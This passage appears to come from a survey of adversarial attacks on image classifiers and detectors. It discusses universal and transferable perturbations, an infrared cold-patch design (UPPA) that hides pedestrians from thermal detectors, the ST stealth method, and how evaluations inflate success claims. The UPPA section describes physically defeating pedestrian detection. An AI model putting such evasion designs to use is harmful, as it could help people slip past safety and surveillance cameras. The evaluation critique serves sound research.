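The mask m is 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and a limit on the patch's area replaces ε. To work in many scenes, v also has to be effective at different positions, sizes and angles.

People can see an adversarial patch placed in a physical scene, so stealth means that it looks harmless. A colourful sticker on a table may pass for decoration, and someone who notices it has no obvious reason to connect it with a vision model's mistakes.

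### A cold patch for infrared cameras

Infrared cameras record heat instead of visible colour, so a printed pattern is of little use against them. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents UPPA, which hides pedestrians from infrared detectors with cold patches worn on the body. Fine detail would blur because heat spreads and infrared cameras have low resolution, so UPPA uses a grid of cold blocks with smoothly curved edges. The attacker chooses which blocks to include and how far their edges bend, using only the detector's confidence scores.

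The attack succeeds if the detector found a pedestrian before the attack but its confidence falls below 0.5 afterwards. Hu and colleagues computed patterns on FLIR v1_3, a collection of infrared street images, and tested them on four other collections. The success rate against the detector YOLOF rose from 86.45% on FLIR v1_3 to 95.83% on MFNet, but against YOLOv3 it fell from 62.42% on FLIR v1_3 to 34.27% on M3FD, which has more varied weather.

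Those changes could come from the pattern or from the new images. Hu and colleagues also computed patterns directly on each collection, which helps to separate the two:

| Detector and test images | Pattern from FLIR v1_3 | Pattern from the same collection as the test images |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOF on MFNet | 95.83% | 93.75% |
| YOLOv3 on M3FD | 34.27% | 35.66% |
| YOLOF on LLVIP | 36.63% | 97.14% |
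| YOLOX on LLVIP | 94.29% | 53.47% |

In the first two rows, the pattern from FLIR v1_3 did about as well as one made for the new images, so the rise and fall mostly reflect how easy it is to hide pedestrians in each collection. In the third row, the pattern failed to generalise to night scenes. The fourth row suggests a problem with the search itself, since a pattern made for the test collection should not do 41 points worse than one from elsewhere. Averaged over all nine detectors, the FLIR v1_3 pattern did 3 to 6 points worse on each collection than a pattern made for that collection.

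The cross-model results are harder to interpret. The pattern computed on YOLOv3 had published success rates of 35% to 63% on the other six convolutional detectors, but only 26% and 14% on two transformers. A pattern computed on the transformer DETR succeeded on only 20.2% of pedestrians when tested on DETR itself, yet its published rates on convolutional detectors include 91.67% on YOLOF and 90.00% on Mask R-CNN.

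These high rates probably describe a small and favourable selection, in which Hu and colleagues counted only cases that had already fooled the source model. The paper doesn't say so, but the 20.2% matches 20 successes out of 99, and the transfer rates match fractions with denominators of 20 or less, such as 11/12 and 18/20. The other rows fit the same explanation. If it is right, the rates overstate how often a pattern would fool an unknown detector.

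In outdoor tests against YOLOv3, the worn patches succeeded 92.59% of the time, with the rate falling from 100% at distances of up to 6 metres to 85.29% at 8.4 metres. Some of this success may come just from covering a warm body with something cold. In the digital tests, random search over the same kinds of shapes reached 55.41%, compared with 62.42% for the full method. Outdoor tests with the same patches in an arbitrary layout would show how much the optimised shape matters.

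Stealth depends on the observer. Passers-by cannot see the patches under opaque clothing, although Hu and colleagues used a transparent raincoat to show the layout. Someone watching the infrared feed would see dark shapes on the pedestrian's body. Twenty volunteers gave pictures of UPPA an average stealth rating of 3.60 out of 5, compared with 2.55 to 3.20 for three earlier designs.

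## Which goals conflict, and how should claims about them be tested?

An attacker may want a single perturbation that works on new inputs and unknown models and that neither people nor software notice. Most of the attacks described so far aim at only some of these goals. The full problem is to find the v that maximises

P( f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ), for x drawn from μ and f drawn from F

subject to four limits:

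- Size: ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε
- Visibility: P( a person notices v in x + v ) ≤ a
- Detectability: P( a detector flags x + v ) ≤ b
- Side effects: P( f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ) ≤ c, for x drawn from the inputs that the attacker wants to spare

F is the family of models the victim might belong to, and a, b and c are the largest shares the attacker will accept. If the attacker wants to spare some classes, μ covers only the others.

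### What each requirement costs

Each limit on the perturbation rules out some candidates, so adding one either lowers the best attainable success or leaves it unchanged. Requiring the perturbation to generalise has the same effect. Suppose the best perturbation for model A fools it on 90% of inputs and the best one for model B fools it on 80%. A single perturbation v for both can average at most 85%, and it reaches 85% only if it does as well on each model as that model's best perturbation.

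The size of the trade-off varies widely. Sparing 95 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 made the attack about 14 points less effective on the other five, while hiding a targeted UAP from an entropy-based detector made it half a point less effective.

These limits apply to the best possible perturbation, which attackers rarely find. In tests by Shafahi and colleagues, for example, the classifier was about three times as accurate against plain gradient descent as against other optimisers. An attacker using plain gradient descent could therefore switch optimisers, reduce the perturbation budget a little, and probably gain in both success and stealth.

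Transfer leaves even more room for improvement, because the attacker can't measure success on unknown models while computing v. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reports that one per-input attack, IR, transferred better to convolutional networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 16 than with a budget of 32. Every perturbation that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one, so the attack at 32 had missed better solutions.

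### An attack that improved success and stealth together

*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks by their whole curves of success against visibility, traced by varying ε. One attack Pareto-dominates another if it is no worse on either measure and better on at least one.

Their method, ST, modifies an existing attack to maximise

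loss(f(x + v), y) − λ‖v‖∞, subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε

The penalty discourages large peaks in v even within the budget. At each step, the existing attack supplies a direction u, and ST moves v along u − w, where w is a correction that starts at zero. The program clips v to the budget and adds a multiple of the updated v to w. It then shrinks w until the absolute values of its entries add up to at most λ. Shrinking subtracts the same amount from the size of every entry and sets the small ones to zero, so w mainly reduces the largest values of v.

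The attacks are per-input, not universal. ST takes one image and its label and returns a perturbation for that image.

Dai and colleagues measured stealth in nine ways. Six measures compare the altered image with the original: PSNR (pixel differences), MS-SSIM (SSIM at several scales), LPIPS, DISTS (structure and texture), TOPIQ-FR (quality in light of the image's content) and LF (changes to coarse detail). NIQE and CLIP-IQA judge the altered image alone, and FID compares the statistics of whole sets of images. The table shows results at ε = 16 for PGD and for two stronger attacks, MI-FGSM and OPS, with and without ST:

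| Measure | PGD | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with ST | OPS | OPS with ST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 32.0% | 42.9% | 44.2% | 96.1% | 95.7% |
| PSNR (higher is better) | 28.61 | 26.92 | 29.48 | 26.18 | 27.00 |
| MS-SSIM (higher) | 0.953 | 0.923 | 0.953 | 0.879 | 0.897 |
| LPIPS (lower) | 0.155 | 0.289 | 0.198 | 0.293 | 0.257 |
| DISTS (lower) | 0.172 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 0.276 | 0.266 |
| TOPIQ-FR (higher) | 0.741 | 0.606 | 0.701 | 0.440 | 0.456 |
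| LF (lower) | 0.0164 | 0.0228 | 0.0168 | 0.0337 | 0.0309 |
| NIQE (lower) | 8.29 | 13.08 | 10.36 | 6.75 | 5.76 |
| CLIP-IQA (higher) | 0.552 | 0.513 | 0.546 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| FID (lower) | 40.9 | 59.9 | 57.7 | 143.2 | 136.0 |

Across seven attacks and nine measures, ST improved stealth in 62 of 63 comparisons, the exception being FID for PGD. The peak of v usually stayed at ε, so Dai and colleagues suggest that ST works by leaving fewer values at that limit.

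PGD looks stealthier than OPS on eight of the nine measures, but it succeeds a third as often. Dai and colleagues report that *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025), which evaluates 23 transfer attacks, found the same pattern at this budget, with almost all of them more visible than PGD. The order changes when attacks are compared at equal success rates. To reach about 50% success, MI-FGSM needed a budget of 22, while a newer attack, MDCSMEF, needed 6.

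Dai and colleagues conclude that the conflict between transfer and stealth is an artefact of testing at a fixed budget. That is a good argument about how to rank attacks, but an attacker who has already chosen one still faces the trade-off. With ST, raising the budget of MI-FGSM from 16 to 20 increased its success by six points but made the perturbation larger. Both goals can improve "for free", a phrase from the subtitle of *Adversarial Example Soups* (2024), only when the earlier method was not optimal.

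Some details make the gains less certain:

- The success rates average seven unseen models and the surrogate. If PGD fooled the surrogate on every image, its 32.0% corresponds to about 22% on the unseen models.
- Dai and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty separately for each attack, using the same 1,000 images on which they report results. This may exaggerate the gains in stealth.
- Success rose for six of the seven attacks, but sometimes by very little. For the attack DIM, the increase from 57.05% to 57.20% amounts to 12 more successes in 8,000 combinations of image and model.
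- No people judged the images, and the measures can disagree. A different penalty, on the sum of absolute changes, gave a better NIQE score than ST's but a worse LPIPS score.

OPS with ST also compared well with attacks designed for stealth. With a vision transformer as the surrogate and success rates of about 63%, it had an LPIPS distance of 0.042, compared with 0.156 for CAME, the lowest of the three stealth attacks. Most of the difference probably comes from OPS itself, since adding ST on this surrogate lowered LPIPS by an average of only 7.1% at ε = 16.

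A universal attacker could add the same penalty while averaging the loss over many images. The perturbations of Khrulkov and Oseledets would be a good test case, because all their values are at the limit. But the same v has to work for all images, so there may be less room to lower its peaks without reducing the success rate.

### Four cells and a noise baseline

A claim that a perturbation is "doubly universal" needs a test that varies the inputs and the models separately. In an invented example, an attacker computes v on some images and surrogates, then measures the fooling ratio in four cells:

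| | Models used to compute v | New models |
|---|---|---|
| Images used to compute v | 90% | 47% |
| New images | 85% | 45% |

Random noise of the same size changes 20% of labels in every cell. The perturbation generalises well to new images, where its success rate falls by only 5 points to 85%, but the rate falls to 45% when the models are new as well. Reporting only one of these figures would hide either the small loss on new images or the large loss on new models. The rate is 47% on the original images with new models, so the loss on new models has little to do with new images.

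Measured from the noise baseline, the advantage falls from 65 points to 25, so only about 38% of it transfers. Comparing the raw rates of 45% and 85% overstates the transfer, putting it at just over half.

An attack's error rate can be misleading without the model's error rate on unaltered images. In the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues, an ordinary vision transformer misclassified 7.5% of images under the per-input attack I-FGSM, while an adversarially trained model misclassified 39.7%. Under the much stronger GRA, the rates were 46.3% and 49.7%. The defended model's higher rate under I-FGSM probably arose because it already misclassified many unaltered images, rather than because the attack was five times as effective against it.

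The noise has to be the same size as v under the norm that limits v. With an ℓ∞ budget, that means setting every value to +ε or −ε, as Co and colleagues did. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has only about 58% of that ℓ2 norm, so it is an easier baseline to beat.

Another option is to report how much larger random noise has to be to match the attack's fooling rate. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022), a UAP with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 fooled a network on 40% of validation images, and random noise needed a norm of 10,000 to do the same.

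Procedural noise is a harder baseline. The Perlin pattern that Co and colleagues found most effective on Inception v3 also caused error rates of 86.7% on VGG-19, 77.4% on ResNet-50 and 58.2% on Inception ResNet v2, at an ℓ∞ budget of 16. Those models misclassified 20% to 29% of the unaltered images. An attack that uses gradients from a surrogate should beat such a pattern on unseen models to show that the surrogate helps.

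Tests on "new models" should also include more than close relatives of the surrogate, such as VGG-19 when the surrogate is VGG-16. A stricter test excludes whole architecture families, such as all transformers, from both crafting the attack and choosing its settings. Models trained on different data should form a separate held-out group, because attacks transferred little between families of driving planners.

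### A thousand images but only five models

Suppose the 45% comes from 1,000 new images on one new model. The standard error is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

so the 95% margin is about 3 points either way. This margin covers only the choice of images.

Suppose the 45% is an average over five new models, with fooling ratios of 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 20%. The standard deviation between models is about 21 points. Even if the five were a random sample of all the models a victim might use, the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 19% to 71%, which includes the noise level of 20%. Testing more models would narrow this interval far more than testing more images, which would barely change it.

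In practice, researchers choose models that are popular and easy to download. Many of these were trained on the same photographs and share components, so five of them provide less information than five independent draws. Co and colleagues compared how well different noise patterns worked on different models and found correlations of at least 0.80 between models. They suggest that shared training data and similar components may be the reason.

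Zhang and colleagues tested DM-UAP on 50,000 images and five convolutional networks. Their results are precise for those five networks but provide much weaker evidence about other models.

Evaluators should also repeat the attack with different random samples of training images and separately trained copies of the surrogate. Each change gives a different perturbation v, so a single run doesn't show how much the results vary.

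### The most visible images

One image on which the perturbation is obvious may be enough to expose a universal attack, even if the perturbation's average stealth score is good. Suppose people notice v on 2% of images. If an attacker uploads 200 images and somebody looks at each, the chance that nobody notices anything is 0.98²⁰⁰, or under 2%, assuming the images are independent. Once a defender has identified v, they can look for it in the other 199 images, whereas a per-input attacker would lose only the image that gave the attack away.

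Researchers who can't measure how often people notice the perturbation v across images can instead report a perceptual score for the worst 5% of images. In a test set of 1,000, that is 50 images, enough to show a random sample of them rather than the usual hand-picked examples. The single worst image is less useful for comparing papers because larger test sets tend to contain worse ones.

### How test choices have inflated claims

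The best evidence that claims are inflated concerns the choice of victim models. Yu and colleagues tested 12 per-input attacks on 18 models and concluded that earlier work, which mostly used convolutional networks, often overestimated transfer. The table averages their published rates for three attacks computed on ResNet-50 at an ℓ∞ budget of 16. SGM and LinBP change how gradients flow back through the surrogate. Spiking networks signal in discrete pulses, and the dynamic networks examine selected parts of an image in steps.

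| Victims | PGD | SGM | LinBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three other convolutional networks | 34.0% | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Four spiking networks | 45.4% | 68.7% | 82.9% |
| Three dynamic networks | 8.4% | 23.6% | 23.3% |
| Seven transformers | 3.4% | 16.3% | 11.4% |

LinBP is the best attack on convolutional networks and SGM the best on transformers, so which one does better on average depends on how many victim models of each type the researchers include. Yu and colleagues also counted the images that fooled all 18 models, including the surrogate. These made up 0.52% of the total with LinBP, and at most 5.56% with any combination of attack and surrogate.

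The high fooling rates on spiking networks may reflect the fragility of those networks as much as the transferability of the attack. PGD perturbations computed on a vision transformer fooled a spiking version of ResNet-34 on 57.3% of images but ResNet-50 on only 10.2%. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the spiking networks' poor robustness. A comparison with random noise could have tested this explanation.

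The published rates exclude images that failed to fool the surrogate, ResNet-50. This favours IR, which fooled ResNet-50 on 92.8% of images, while most rival attacks fooled it on nearly all. IR's published rate on VGG16 is 66.3%, compared with 62.0% for MI-FGSM. When all images are counted, IR fooled both models on 61.6%, about the same as MI-FGSM.

Weak baselines have also made new methods look better than they are. Wang and colleagues found that several later attacks did worse than MI-FGSM under common conditions. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) makes such comparisons easier by bringing more than 30 transfer attacks into one benchmark. For universal attacks, *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) compared UAPs trained with different loss functions under the same settings.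 The cosine loss, the simplest of the similarity-based losses, had the highest overall fooling rate in untargeted attacks. Part of the published advantage of more elaborate losses may therefore come from other differences in training.

In *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021), procedural noise caused higher error rates than Fast Feature Fool, GD-UAP and the 2016 algorithm. The paper proposes these noise attacks, so the comparison isn't independent, but it is another reason to include procedural noise as a baseline.

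The evidence on unequal budgets is less direct. Yu and colleagues found that the ranking of attacks changed with ε, so a lead at one budget may not hold at another. Some universal attacks, such as GUAP, also have an extra budget that other attacks lack. Varying ε for every method, as Dai and colleagues did, allows a fair comparison between attacks that only add noise. Comparing these attacks with distortions or patches requires a common measure of visibility, and the most direct one is whether people notice the change.
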